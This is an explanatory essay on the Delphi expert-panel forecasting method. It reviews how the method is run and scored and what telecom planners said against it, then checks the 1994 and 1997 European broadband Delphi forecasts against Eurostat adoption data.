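# Can Delphi Panels Forecast AI Progress? Evidence from Telecommunications and from AI

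## What the Delphi method is and how a forecast is judged

The Delphi method is a way of forecasting with a panel of experts. The panelists answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, and each panelist may then change their forecast. After two or more rounds, the organisers take the median or mean of the final answers as the group's forecast. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation then working for the US Air Force, devised the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Companies and governments have since used it to forecast technology, sales and population, and physicians use it to agree on treatment guidelines.

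Telephone companies adopted the method early, and people often say it proved unreliable in telecommunications planning. Researchers now ask panels similar questions about artificial intelligence (AI), such as what year a machine will be able to do a given kind of work. Whether the telecommunications record should count against those AI forecasts depends on what "unreliable" means and what the telephone planners were trying to predict.

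### Why RAND built it

In the first Delphi study, RAND's experts took the role of Soviet planners. They chose targets in American industry and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a set amount. Linstone and Turoff (1975) explain in *The Delphi Method* that the study relied on opinion because a calculation would have required costly data collection and programs almost too large for the computers of the day. Even then, the result would have depended mostly on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy.

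In a study that Brown (1968) describes in *Delphi Process*, seven experts answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at first and about three times the smallest at the end. Nobody could check the final figure, so the study showed that the procedure could bring experts' estimates closer together, but not that the estimates were right.

The obvious alternative was to put the seven in a room. Dalkey (1969), one of the method's inventors, gives three objections to this in *The Delphi Method*. The person who talks most influences the group, though talking a lot has very little to do with knowing a lot. Much of the conversation serves the participants' interests and does little to solve the problem. People also shift their judgments towards those of the majority.

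### How a panel works

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, name four features a Delphi procedure must have: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical group answer. Anonymity lets panelists contradict more prominent colleagues and change their own minds without losing face. Repeated rounds give them chances to do both. Controlled feedback means panelists see only what the organisers pass on, usually a median and sometimes written rationales. The group answer is a number calculated from everyone's last forecast, so panelists don't have to agree on a joint statement; Steiner (2026) describes it as aggregation "rather than forced agreement".

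A Delphi study begins with the choice of experts. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 from different specialities, though some published studies have used hundreds. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) reports that Olaf Helmer, who created the method with Dalkey and also published as Helmer-Hirschberg, thought very narrow specialists made poor panelists and preferred people who could take in the bigger picture.

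In a classical Delphi, the first questionnaire is open-ended. Panelists list the developments they think important, and the organisers turn the list into precise questions. Most organisers now skip this step and write the questions themselves. In technology forecasting, they usually ask for the year by which a development has a 50 percent chance of having happened, a practice that goes back to RAND's 1964 long-range forecasting study.

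Suppose eight panelists answer 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2040, 2046 and 2074. The median, with as many answers above it as below, is 2035. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, runs from 2031 to 2043. The mean is 2040 because the single answer of 2074 pulls it about five years later, which is a good reason to use the median.

In the second round every panelist sees the median and the range. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, invites those outside the range, here the four who said 2028, 2030, 2046 and 2074, to defend their answers or reconsider them. Brown follows one question, the size of the world's population in 2000, through all four rounds of such an exercise. Panelists with low estimates pointed to birth control, prosperity, war and disease. Those with high estimates expected better medicine and farming, and doubted that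 enough people would accept birth control. In the third round the panelists, still anonymous, criticised one another's reasons and gave figures for the birth and death rates they had assumed. In the fourth they read the counter-arguments and gave a final estimate.

Suppose our eight panelists, after reading such reasons, now answer 2030, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2036, 2038, 2040 and 2074. The interquartile range has shrunk from twelve years to six. Most Delphi panels produce this narrowing, which is called convergence. But the median is still 2035, so if the machine appears in 2027, both rounds' forecasts were eight years too late.

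Organisers disagree about when to stop. In *The Delphi method*, a chapter of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, the rounds continue until the facilitator considers the spread of answers small enough. Khodyakov and colleagues advise against this because panelists in the minority may give in just to end the process. They prefer to set the number of rounds beforehand. Rowe and Wright would stop once the answers are stable, even though this can leave wide disagreement, and they think it a mistake to add rounds in the hope of removing it. They think three rounds are generally enough, and people drop out as the rounds go on. The forecast is then the median of the final round's answers, with every panelist counting equally.

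### Surveys, markets and panels without rounds

In a one-time survey, each expert answers once without seeing anyone else's answers. A survey can reach thousands of people and, if enough reply, indicate what a whole profession thinks, whereas a Delphi panel is small and hand-picked. The first round of a Delphi looks much like a survey, but Rowe and Wright suspect that panelists who expect others to see their estimates may think harder about them.

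Some organisers allow discussion. Health researchers often use a "modified Delphi", in which 9 to 18 experts rate treatments privately, meet to discuss the ratings, and then rate again. The meeting clears up misunderstandings, but it also ends the anonymity, which removes some of the protection against outspoken colleagues. Organisers of a "policy Delphi" recruit people with opposing views in order to map the disagreement.

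In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 30 cents, the traders are in effect giving the event a probability of about 30 percent. They don't have to explain their trades. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007), in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, contrast this "black box" with the written reasons a Delphi produces, but warn that panel members may conform under group pressure. Markets are also awkward for events decades away, because somebody must eventually settle the contract.

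A real-time Delphi uses a questionnaire but has no rounds. Software recalculates the median and the range whenever somebody answers, and panelists can change their numbers as often as they like until the organisers close the exercise. Linstone and Turoff described a computerised version as early as 1975. Khodyakov and colleagues report that the results resemble those of ordinary panels and that fewer people may drop out. The drawback is that feedback is uneven, because the first panelists to log in either see a simulated group answer or have to wait for real ones.

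### What "reliable" can mean

A forecast is accurate if it comes close to what happens, as when a panel predicts that a machine will arrive in 2035 and it arrives in 2034. Most readers who hear a forecast called reliable will assume that it was accurate in this sense. Only a resolved forecast, one whose outcome is known, can be called accurate.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a panel is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events it gives a 70 percent chance will happen. Rowe and Wright cite a study of badly calibrated entrepreneurs, in which 80 percent of those interviewed put their own chance of success at 70 percent or better, while as few as 33 percent of new businesses survive.

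Dalkey uses "reliability" in yet another sense, to mean whether a second panel of equally competent people would give similar answers. He compares it to reproducibility in experiments, and measured it by drawing pairs of groups from his pool of respondents and correlating their median answers over twenty questions. The correlation rose steadily with group size. Real panels are less reliable because organisers rarely pick experts at random, and critics have long complained that Delphi results depend on who is on the panel. Khodyakov and colleagues therefore recommend running two panels side by side and randomly assigning experts to them. Even perfect agreement between the two would not establish accuracy, because both panels could be too optimistic.

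Finally, people easily mistake agreement within one panel for a better kind of reliability. Even the agreement itself is hard to measure. Khodyakov and colleagues report that their team applied five common types of consensus measure and got results ranging from agreement on almost every question to agreement on none.

In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional Delphi by the standards of social experiments and test design and called it "unreliable". This is a serious criticism, but it does not show how often Delphi forecasts failed.

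### Scoring a probability and scoring a year

The Brier score is the usual measure for probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose a panel gave 80 percent to an event that happened, and 30 percent and 60 percent to two that did not. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.16. Anyone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25, so the panel did somewhat better than that. Good calibration is not enough for a good score. Someone who gives 30 percent to each of ten events, three of which happen, is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.21.

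Technology panels more often give a year, which is harder to score. A median of 2035 for a machine means a 50% chance that it will exist by the end of 2035. The Brier score of that forecast is 0.25 whether or not the machine arrives in time, so the score cannot separate a good median from a bad one. After the event, one can measure how many years too early or too late the panel's date was. If the machine appears in 2029, the date was six years too late. Over many events, about half should happen by their median years. If nearly all of them happen earlier, the panel was too cautious.

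The interquartile range measures how far the experts differ from one another, so it is not a margin of error. Eight experts might all answer 2035, giving a range of zero, even if each thinks any year from 2028 to 2070 is possible.

A forecast is harder to judge before the event happens. In 2026, nobody can yet fault a median of 2035. If the panelists also gave probabilities for 2027 or 2030, we can compute Brier scores for those once those years have passed. If the median year passes without the event, that alone is weak evidence against the panel, because a median implies only even odds that the event will have happened by then, but the error grows with each further year of waiting.

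Scoring only the events that have already happened biases the result. Suppose a panel's median forecast for each of ten machines is 2035, and three of them exist by 2028. Those three forecasts count as at least seven years too late, while the other seven machines, some of which may not arrive before 2050, are not counted. A fairer test compares the three arrivals with the number the panel expected by 2028. If the panelists had given each machine a 30 percent chance of arriving by then, they would have expected three.

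Rowe and Wright also describe a check that can be made before the outcome is known. Forecasters give the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it will not, and the two should add up to 100 percent. Most people pass this check, but when the list of mutually exclusive outcomes is longer, more people give probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent, so some of those probabilities must be too high whatever happens.

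### Possible, widespread, serious

This arithmetic only works if the question is definite, and technology forecasts often mix up three questions. For the video telephone, the first is when one will work, which is a question about capability and best put to engineers. The second is when half of all households will own one, which is a question about adoption. The answer depends on the price, the regulator, how many friends already have one, and whether people want to be seen on calls at home. The third is whether it will cut air travel, which is a question about impact. For AI, the three questions might be when a program can translate a contract as well as a professional, what share of law firms will use it, and what will happen to the translators.

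Forecasts of capability, adoption and impact are checked against different kinds of evidence. A demonstration can settle a capability question, after some argument about the test conditions. Adoption can be measured by counting subscribers or users. Impact is the hardest to score. Khodyakov and colleagues note that forecasting panels rate how likely an event is, when it might happen and how severe its effects would be. A severity rating of 7 out of 9 can't be compared with any observed outcome. Brown quotes a 1964 forecast that automation might bring serious social upheaval. Machines able to do a clerk's work could exist for years before anyone knew whether that forecast was right.

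Loose wording lets panelists answer different questions without noticing. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96 percent of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22 percent still did when the question mentioned letting radicals hold meetings. If a panel is asked "When will we have video telephones?", an expert thinking of a device that works in the laboratory may name a year decades earlier than one thinking of a product sold in shops, and the median of their answers forecasts neither event. A telephone company that asks how many customers will want a service in ten years is asking about adoption, and the panel's answer can be badly wrong even if every engineer on it correctly predicted when the equipment would be available.

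## Where the doubt about Delphi in telecommunications comes from

The claim that Delphi failed in telecommunications planning appears in Wikipedia's article on telecommunications forecasting, which states that the method "is not very reliable and has only worked successfully in very rare cases". The article gives no examples of the successes or the failures, and the sentence has no footnote. The nearest footnote, on the line that introduces judgment-based methods, cites *Forecasting*, lecture notes that I. G. Kennedy wrote in 2003 at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg.

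The footnote has no link or page number, and the notes do not seem to be available online. Kennedy may have had data, or may never have written the sentence, but the claim has no visible evidence.

An Ian Kennedy, apparently the same person, was later editor in chief of an online course, *Teletraffic engineering*, by Kennedy, Arubayi and colleagues. Its forecasting module, *Teletraffic engineering/Forecasting Telephony Traffic*, dates from about 2007 and repeats the encyclopedia's account of Delphi without the verdict. The omission proves little, since the writer may have just left the verdict out. The module cites the Wikipedia article for Delphi, so the trail from Wikipedia to Kennedy leads back to Wikipedia.

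*Forecasting Telecommunications Services*, a chapter of management notes on George Mason University's website, gives a similar verdict, also without figures. According to the chapter, Delphi is "better than simple guess but it is very risky". Its procedure is to ask department heads where the organisation is going, weight their answers for knowledge and optimism, and average them. Nobody sees anyone else's answer, so this is a one-time survey and the warning is not evidence about Delphi proper.

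The doubt is much older than these pages, however, and people who forecast telecommunications demand for a living gave reasons for it.

### Why planners turned to panels

Telephone companies usually forecast by extending past data. *Forecasting Market Demand for New Telecommunications Services* (McBurney, Parsons and Green, 2000) points out that this is impossible for an entirely new service, which has no past data. Wright (1998), for example, used a Delphi to forecast the 2000 market for a switch that collects an office's voice, data and video traffic and sends it over a broadband network. The switch had only just come on sale, so there were almost no sales to extrapolate.

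If planners extrapolate when they have data and convene a panel when they have none, the panels get the hardest questions. Delphi could then have a worse record than extrapolation even if it were the better method for those questions.

### Agreement to avoid extra work

Computer Sciences Corporation's *Study Plan to Identify Long Term National Telecommunications Needs and Priorities* (1974) is a handbook, written for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, on how to run a Delphi about the country's telecommunications needs between 1985 and 1995. It presents Delphi as a proven way to gather expert estimates. However, its definition of the method says that Delphi is strictly "not a forecasting technique, but a means for obtaining a consensus". NASA had also asked the contractor for safeguards against a "spurious" consensus.

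Such a consensus can arise because panelists who move inside the interquartile range no longer have to defend their answers in writing. The handbook reprints an account of a workshop that Olaf Helmer ran at a management conference, where 23 delegates went through all four questionnaires. One of the problems that came up was a tendency to move towards the middle range to avoid writing a justification.

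In the earlier example of eight panelists, the one who answered 2074 could avoid writing the essay by changing the answer to 2043, the upper edge of the range. If all four panelists outside the range moved to its nearest edge, the gap between the earliest and latest answers would shrink from 46 years to 12, even though no one had changed their mind. The median would stay the same, but the panel would look much more certain than it was.

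This objection counts against repeated feedback, since people who answer only once cannot move their answers into the group's range. Computer Sciences Corporation suggested several remedies: choose panelists who will defend an unpopular view, mix the disciplines, test the panel on a question whose answer is already known, and have senior managers inside and outside NASA review the results. The test question is a good idea, but the management review is more doubtful because it brings back the senior opinions that anonymity keeps out.

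### What the experts know

In the late 1970s, Canada's Department of Communications was promoting Telidon, a system for showing pages of information on a television set, and the government had just committed about $9 million to it over four years. Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979), written with a London consultancy, compares thirteen ways of estimating whether people would want such services. The consultants judged whether each method was usable for new products, and Delphi was the only one to which they gave a plain "no".

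The consultants thought the pressure to agree was a lesser problem. Their main complaint was that a Delphi is hardly ever more than an opinion poll, and so depends entirely on what the panelists know about the subject. Organisers also tend to recruit technical experts, who are rarely good forecasters as well, though the consultants added that no other group had shown a special talent for forecasting either. Bell Canada had tried to get round the problem in a study published in 1976 by including educators, welfare workers, students and housewives on its panels as well as researchers, but the consultants thought this had not helped very much.

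The one exception they allowed was that Delphi might do better when panelists have basic data on each question, which organisers seldom provide. This weakens the case against feedback, because the rounds of a Delphi are a convenient way to hand out data. A one-time survey of the same badly informed people would have the same problem, and its organisers would have less chance to correct it.

The "no" also has weaker support than it appears to. Roger W. Hough and Associates called their own treatment "cursory and perhaps even heavy handed", and much of their support comes from Sackman's general critique, which they quote second-hand. They also had a stake in the comparison, since one of the consultants had developed two of the thirteen methods and the London firm was building a third. They rated all three higher than Delphi.

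Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, raised two objections to Delphi when American telephone companies were considering fibre-optic networks to the home. He wrote that Delphi "brings some discipline to informed guesses" but makes no systematic use of existing data. He added that it is not clear how to define an expert so that we can expect the person to forecast well.

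Helmer's workshop shows how much the choice of experts can matter. The 23 participants estimated when half of all households would have a computer console connected to a central computer and data bank, and their median answer was 2010. The median among the eight who had rated themselves most competent on the question was 1985, so keeping only their answers would have moved the forecast 25 years earlier. Helmer had not picked the participants for their knowledge, so neither date is good evidence of what real experts expected.

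Elton's best example of expert error is the forecast that electronic mail would easily beat fax. In the late 1970s neither was common in business, and technical experts favored electronic mail because it needs far fewer bits to send a page of text. They were right about the bits, but fax spread faster, presumably because offices found it easier to use and had fewer problems with standards. Elton's objection to experts is therefore a much stronger argument against asking engineers about adoption, whether in one round or four, than against asking them whether a device will work.

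### Experts with something to gain

Elton also suspected that experts in a new field may have a vested interest in its rapid growth. The NASA handbook shows how easily such people could fill a panel. Its suggested sources of nominations include AT&T, Bell Laboratories, Comsat, General Telephone and Electronics, Western Union and Xerox, along with universities and government agencies. The organisers were to choose around 40 people from about 160 names, after a questionnaire designed to weed out "discounters", people interested only in near-term problems. The questionnaire might well have removed some useful sceptics.

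Elton thought the bias went well beyond panels. A manager who wants money to launch a service does not tell superiors that it has a 40 percent chance of success, even if the odds would justify the investment. Promoters of a service that connects people to one another also have to sound confident, because early customers will join only if they expect others to follow. Elton expected most new services to fail at first and most forecasts to predict success anyway.

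If all the panelists earn their living from the same technology, averaging their answers does not remove the error they share. Feedback can make it worse, because optimists see other optimists agreeing with them. Anonymity also prevents panelists from knowing whether the writer of an enthusiastic rationale sells the equipment. But the experts bring this financial interest with them, so a one-time survey of the same people would also be biased.

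The history of mobile telephones does not fit this argument well. McBurney and colleagues quote the International Telecommunication Union's head of forecasting, who found that equipment suppliers, network operators and consultancies had consistently underestimated the market. In 1995, credible forecasts of the number of mobile customers in 2000 ranged from 200 million to 350 million. By early 1999 an industry association was forecasting 426 million. The earlier forecasts were too low even though the forecasters included companies with good reason to be optimistic. However, these forecasts did not come from Delphi panels.

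Experts outside telecommunications have made the same kind of mistake. Computer Sciences Corporation recalled that the aeronautical engineer Nevil Shute Norway, an optimist about civil aviation, predicted in 1929 that airliners would cruise at no more than 130 miles an hour in 1980. A stake in a technology is a good reason to check who sat on a panel, but we can't infer from it which way, or how far, to correct the panel's forecast.

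### The alternatives were weak too

Instead of asking experts, a company can try a service out on customers. Roger W. Hough and Associates thought these field trials should work better, but reported that a striking number of services had failed in the market after going through them. The most famous was AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a screen. Trials were also the most expensive of the thirteen methods.

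Elton found very few trials in 25 years that had shown significant demand, apart from those of audio conferencing. Many were too small or too short, or spent too much of their budget on equipment. Customers also had little reason to reorganise their work around a system that might end with the trial. Even successful trials were a poor guide to later adoption. A trial of picture telephones in the criminal justice system in Phoenix, Arizona, went well, as did a two-way cable television service for elderly people in Reading, Pennsylvania, but neither technology spread afterwards.

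Asking customers didn't help much either. The Canadian consultants noted that people questioned about an unfamiliar service don't know whether they would buy it, but answer anyway to avoid seeming ignorant. Elton saw no evidence that surveys of potential users had any value for predicting demand. Market researchers try to correct for false enthusiasm with rules of thumb. McBurney and colleagues describe a typical one, which counts 80 percent of people who say "very likely" as future buyers, along with 65 percent of those who say "likely" and 50 percent of those who are neutral. The weights assume that people carry out stronger intentions more often.

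Such research helped launch the satellite telephone companies of the 1990s. Satellite ventures asked investors for about $50 billion, and most of those who invested did so after seeing market research that suggested enough demand. Two of the three mobile satellite operators, Iridium and ICO, went bankrupt. Their failure had several causes, but large customer surveys had not prevented a bad forecast.

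The Canadian consultants preferred historical analogy, a sensible check that needs no panel. The forecaster compares a new service with the early growth of older ones. An earlier study had suggested that 600,000 Telidon sets might be in use by 1986. If 3,000 were in place in 1980, the number would have to grow about 140 percent a year for six years. American telephones had grown an average of 80 percent a year over their first five years. Television had grown 320 percent a year, so the figure was not impossible, but the consultants thought it too optimistic.

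Elton pointed out that historical analogy compares a new service only with older services that succeeded. It can therefore give only an upper limit on demand, and a company cannot use it to find out whether anybody will want the new service. Of the analytical methods Elton reviewed, only Delphi and models of how users choose between services avoided the assumption of success. Delphi, which the Canadians marked "no", at least allows panelists to answer "never", while the models usually could not be tested until the service was on sale.

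The final forecast can hide that doubt, depending on how the organisers report it. Elton gives the example of a service that has a 50 percent chance of success and will have demand of *D* if it succeeds. The expected demand is 0.5*D*, but actual demand will almost certainly be near *D* or near zero. A panel's median or mean can hide the same split. Organisers could ask first for the probability that the service will survive and then for its size if it does, which would let them score the first answer separately.

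McBurney and colleagues went further and argued that accuracy is the wrong test for forecasts of new products, partly because the forecasters may be able to influence the market themselves. They proposed judging a forecast by whether the reasons for it are convincing. That may suit a company that has to decide quickly, but a convincing forecast can still be wrong, as investors in satellite telephones discovered.

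Elton concluded that nobody could forecast demand for the new broadband services with any confidence, and that governments should let companies build the networks gradually and learn from the results. He added that weak methods survive because forecasts take so many years to check that poor forecasters stay in business. The critics of Delphi drew on long experience and gave good reasons, but they also lacked this kind of check, since none of them scored a set of Delphi forecasts against what later happened.

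## Telecommunications Delphi forecasts compared with what happened

Critics of Delphi in telecommunications never scored a set of its forecasts, but we can now do this for a few panels. The best documented are two surveys, from 1994 and 1997, in which experts forecast how many households in Western Europe would have a broadband connection. Companies did not yet sell broadband to homes, so the panelists had no sales to extrapolate. Most European households now have it, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has tracked its growth.

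### How the broadband panels worked

Kjell Stordahl of Telenor, the Norwegian telephone company, worked on both surveys for research projects funded by the European Commission. In 1994 the organisers surveyed about 100 experts in ten countries by post. In October 1997 they handed out the questionnaires at a workshop on multimedia networks in Aveiro, Portugal. *Long term forecasts for broadband demand* (Stordahl and Rand, 1999) reports that 36 experts answered the first round and 32 the second.

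Both surveys count as Delphis because panelists answered twice and saw the group's median answers in between. Anonymity was probably weaker in Aveiro, where people could compare answers over lunch.

The 1997 questionnaire gave panelists some of the basic data that the Canadian consultants of 1979 had said organisers seldom supply. Each set of questions began with a description of a possible use of broadband, such as ordering films from a video library, along with a diagram and the speed required. Panelists estimated how many minutes a day a household would spend on it at each of five hourly prices. They also forecast the percentage of households that would have a connection at each of three speeds in 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015.

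In the second round, panelists saw the first round's medians. For home entertainment, the median was 70 minutes a day at a price of 0.5 ECU an hour (the ECU was the forerunner of the euro), 12 minutes at 5 ECU and one minute at 20 ECU. Stordahl and Rand do not mention any written rationales, so panelists who changed their answers seem to have done so after seeing little more than the medians.

The answers moved much closer together, as they had in 1994, and Stordahl and Rand concluded that a third round was unnecessary. We cannot tell whether the answers also became more accurate. The published round-by-round comparison covers minutes of use at different hourly prices, but the companies mostly sold broadband for a flat monthly fee, so there is no outcome to compare with either round.

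### The forecasts and the adjustments

The 1994 panel expected 5 percent of households to have a 2 Mbit/s connection in 2000, 10 percent in 2005 and 15 percent in 2010. For the same years, the 1997 panel expected 4, 12 and 23 percent. For faster connections, the median forecasts were 1, 2 and 5 percent for 8 Mbit/s in the 1994 panel, and 2, 5 and 13 percent for 25 Mbit/s with a slow return channel in the 1997 panel.

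Stordahl and Rand then changed the 1997 figures by hand. They thought companies would also sell 8 Mbit/s connections, which the questionnaire had left out, and that the panel had been too optimistic about 25 Mbit/s. They therefore relabelled the demand for 25 Mbit/s with a slow return channel as demand for 8 Mbit/s, and raised it by 10 percent because a slower connection should be easier to sell. They also cut the forecasts for 2000, from 4 percent to 2 percent for 2 Mbit/s and to 0.5 percent for 8 Mbit/s. Their adjusted totals for all speeds were 2.6 percent in 2000, 20 percent in 2005, 45 percent in 2010 and 75 percent in 2015.

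These changes made a large difference only to the forecast for 2000, for which the panel's own answers add up to at least 6 percent, more than twice the adjusted total. For 2005 and 2010, they mainly moved households from one speed to another. The adjusted figures for the separate speeds add up to 20.5 percent for 2005 and 46 percent for 2010, slightly more than the printed totals. The 2005 and 2010 totals therefore still reflect what the panel thought, but the 2000 total is mostly the judgment of two analysts writing about a year before the forecast date.

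Adding up the forecasts for each speed gives only a rough total. The sum of several medians need not equal the median of the panelists' own totals, and some panelists may have counted the same household at two speeds. The 1997 panel's long-run ceilings for the three speeds, after adjustment, were 50, 40 and 25 percent of households, which add up to 115 percent. Stordahl and Rand explain that each speed would reach its ceiling at a different time. Stordahl later gave slightly different totals for both surveys. His total for 2005 from the 1994 panel was 14 percent instead of 12, and his totals from the 1997 panel were 18.2 percent for 2005 and 48.5 percent for 2010.

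### What European households did

In 2002, 6 percent of EU households had broadband, according to *More and more EU households using broadband*, a news item from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Financial Mirror's *Internet usage in the EU25* reprints Eurostat's figures of 23 percent in early 2005 and 32 percent a year later for the 25 countries that were then members. Eurostat (2007) reported 42 percent in early 2007, when the EU had 27 members. A later Eurostat publication gives 55 percent for 2009 and 88 percent for 2019, and ISPreview's *EU broadband coverage reaches 72% of households vs 80% in the UK* (2012) gives 72 percent for 2012. Linear interpolation between these last three figures gives about 61 percent for 2010 and 79 percent for 2015.

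| Year | 1994 panel, all speeds | 1997 panel, adjusted total | EU households with broadband |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6% | 2.6% | below 6% |
| 2005 | 12% | 20% | 23% early in the year, 32% a year later |
| 2010 | 20% | 45% | about 61% |
| 2015 | – | 75% | about 79% |

Both panels were too optimistic about 2000. Each expected at least 6 percent of households to have broadband that year, but the share was only 6 percent in 2002, so it must have been lower in 2000. After that, broadband spread faster than the panels had forecast. The 1994 panel's forecast for 2010 was about a third of the actual share, and the 1997 panel's was about three quarters. The 1997 panel's forecasts for 2005 and 2015 were close.

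The 1994 panel expected 20 percent of households to have broadband by 2010. Households reached that share by early 2005 at the latest, so the forecast was at least five years too late. The 1997 panel expected 45 percent by 2010, and Europe reached that in about 2007, some three years early. The 1997 panel also forecast 20 percent for 2005. If that was for the start of the year, it was wrong by only a few months. If it was for the end of the year, when the share was around 30 percent, it was about a third too low.

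### How far the comparison can be trusted

The word "broadband" changed meaning between the forecasts and the outcomes. In the early 1990s engineers reserved it for connections of at least 2 Mbit/s, and called anything between 128 kbit/s and 2 Mbit/s "wideband". Stordahl notes in *Telecommunications Forecasting*, a 2004 special issue of Telenor's research journal Telektronikk, that the middle category had disappeared and that broadband had come to mean anything faster than ISDN, the digital telephone line. A basic connection in the early 2000s often ran at 512 kbit/s, a quarter of the slowest speed on the 1997 questionnaire.

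Eurostat's totals do not separate connections by speed, so judging the forecasts requires assuming how many were slower than 2 Mbit/s, the panelists' minimum for broadband. If half were slower in early 2005, only about 12 percent of households had broadband by that definition, which would make the 1994 panel's forecast for 2005 exactly right and the 1997 panel's much too optimistic. For 2010, the 1997 forecast would be right if a quarter of connections were slower than 2 Mbit/s. The 1994 forecast would be right only if two thirds were, which is hard to believe after several years of rising speeds. So the 1994 panel was almost certainly too cautious about 2010, but we don't have the data to judge the 1997 panel.

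The forecasts and the Eurostat figures also cover different countries. The panels forecast demand in Western Europe, while Eurostat includes the poorer countries that joined the EU from 2004, which probably lowered the average. In early 2007, when 42 percent of EU households had broadband, only 19 percent of Bulgarian households had any Internet connection, according to Eurostat. Compared with Western Europe alone, the panels would look somewhat more pessimistic than they do in the table.

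How accurate the forecast looks also depends on how broadband households are counted. Eurostat surveys households, whereas Stordahl started from the number of lines companies had sold and subtracted an estimate for business customers. He estimated that 11.4 percent of Western European households had broadband at the end of 2003 and expected about 19 percent by the end of 2004. If he was right, the 1997 forecast of 20 percent for 2005 was almost exactly right.

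Stordahl, who had helped to produce both sets of forecasts, judged the 1994 ones "a little bit pessimistic" and the 1997 ones "rather good". Because he was writing in 2004, he could compare the forecasts for 2005 and 2010 only with newer forecasts. Later figures support his judgment of the 1997 forecasts but suggest that the 1994 ones were less accurate than he judged. He also said that two surveys were too few for general conclusions, and they still are.

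In the same article he called the 1997 forecasts for 25 Mbit/s too optimistic. The panel overestimated the speed of the connections and underestimated how many there would be by 2010. The two errors partly cancelled in the total for 2005, because the forecast included fast connections that households did not yet have and left out slow ones that the panel had not been asked about. A company could have used that total to decide how many customers to plan for, but it would have overspent if it had used the same answers to decide how many fast lines to build.

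Stordahl also says in the 1994 panel's defense that neither DSL, which runs over ordinary telephone wires, nor cable modems, which use the television cable, was known at the time. Together they supplied about 96 percent of Western Europe's home broadband at the end of 2003. This means that a panel could make a fair forecast of adoption for 2005 without knowing how the service would work. Engineers who foresaw DSL might still have misjudged how many people would buy it.

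### Whether other forecasters did better

A forecast that is 25 percent too low may still be the best available. From 2000 to 2004, consultancies also forecast broadband in Western Europe, by then with early sales data. Stordahl found that most of them consistently forecast too little. Their first forecasts relied too heavily on North America, where cable modems dominated, and badly underestimated DSL.

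He also compared their figures with a 1998 forecast that a later EU project had based on the 1997 Delphi, with some adjustments. He grouped it with three other low long-term forecasts, two by the consultancy Jupiter, from 2003 and 2004, and one by the consultancy Forrester, from 2003. Of the four, the Delphi-based forecast showed by far the strongest growth towards the end of the period, which later proved to be the right direction. Its figure for 2003, made five years ahead, was between 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points below the actual 11.4 percent, an error of more than a tenth but less than a third.

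This is a fairly good result for Delphi. The panel had no sales figures, and its forecast was no worse than several that companies were selling five or six years later. However, the comparison comes from someone who worked on the Delphi surveys. It also doesn't show whether feedback contributed to the result, since the same 36 experts might have done just as well answering once.

By 2004 Stordahl no longer used a panel for his own long-term forecast. He fitted a growth curve to several years of data and expected close to 50 percent of households to have broadband in 2008. Eurostat reported 42 percent in early 2007 and 55 percent in 2009, which implies about 48 or 49 percent in 2008. The sales data had clearly helped. In his 2006 thesis, *Long-term telecommunication forecasting*, which evaluates three Delphi surveys, Stordahl stresses that forecasters also need technical knowledge and calculations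 of what each technology costs to install.

### Prices by the hour

Most of the 1997 questionnaire was about how much people would use broadband at different prices. Panelists expected households to use it a good deal at 0.5 ECU an hour, but expected use to fall quickly as the price rose. A year later Stordahl and his Telenor colleague Synnøve Istad put similar questions to a Norwegian panel, which expected two hours of use a day at 5 Norwegian kroner an hour (about 0.6 ECU), one hour at 15 kroner and six minutes at 40 kroner.

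The organisers wrote the questions on the assumption that companies would charge for broadband as they charged for telephone calls, with a subscription and a price for traffic. The questionnaire had no column for a price of zero, which is what an extra hour costs under a flat fee. The panelists could not correct this mistaken assumption by revising their estimates of minutes. They may have been right about how people would respond to hourly charges, but nobody can check, because those charges never became normal.

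Stordahl and Rand also assumed that a 2 Mbit/s connection, including its traffic, would cost a household 1,800 euros a year in 2000 and 500 in the long run. If prices fell faster than this, the error about prices would partly explain the extra customers in 2010, and the panel may have understood households better than its forecast suggests. If the questionnaire had asked separately for the future price and for the share of households that would subscribe at a stated price, the organisers could have found out which answer was wrong.

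Panelists also estimated what households would pay for speed. They thought households would value a 50 Mbit/s connection at twice as much as ISDN, and a 500 Mbit/s connection at only 2.2 times as much. Stordahl and Rand considered this finding important because ordinary telephone wires could carry 50 Mbit/s over short distances, while 500 Mbit/s would probably need optical fibre all the way to the home. The estimates implied that customers would not pay for the fibre. The Norwegian panelists gave even lower figures. Istad and Stordahl suggested that households might really not want to pay more, or that the experts had trouble imagining uses for so much speed.

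### What people would use it for

Panelists on both European panels each chose the three services they thought would matter most, so a service that everybody chose would receive 33 percent of the votes. In 1994 video on demand came first with 28 percent, followed by working from home with 27 percent and video telephony with 18 percent. In 1997 teleworking received 28 percent, information services 25 percent and entertainment 24 percent. The figure for teleworking means that about five panelists in six chose it.

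Two of these results look poor next to what people were doing in 2012. In 1994 electronic newspapers received 3 percent of the votes, and in 1997 banking, which appeared only under "others", received 1 percent, a single vote. According to Eurostat figures reported by ISPreview, 61 percent of the EU's Internet users read news online in 2012 and 54 percent used Internet banking. For comparison, 89 percent used e-mail, 83 percent looked for information about goods and services, and 52 percent posted messages on social media.

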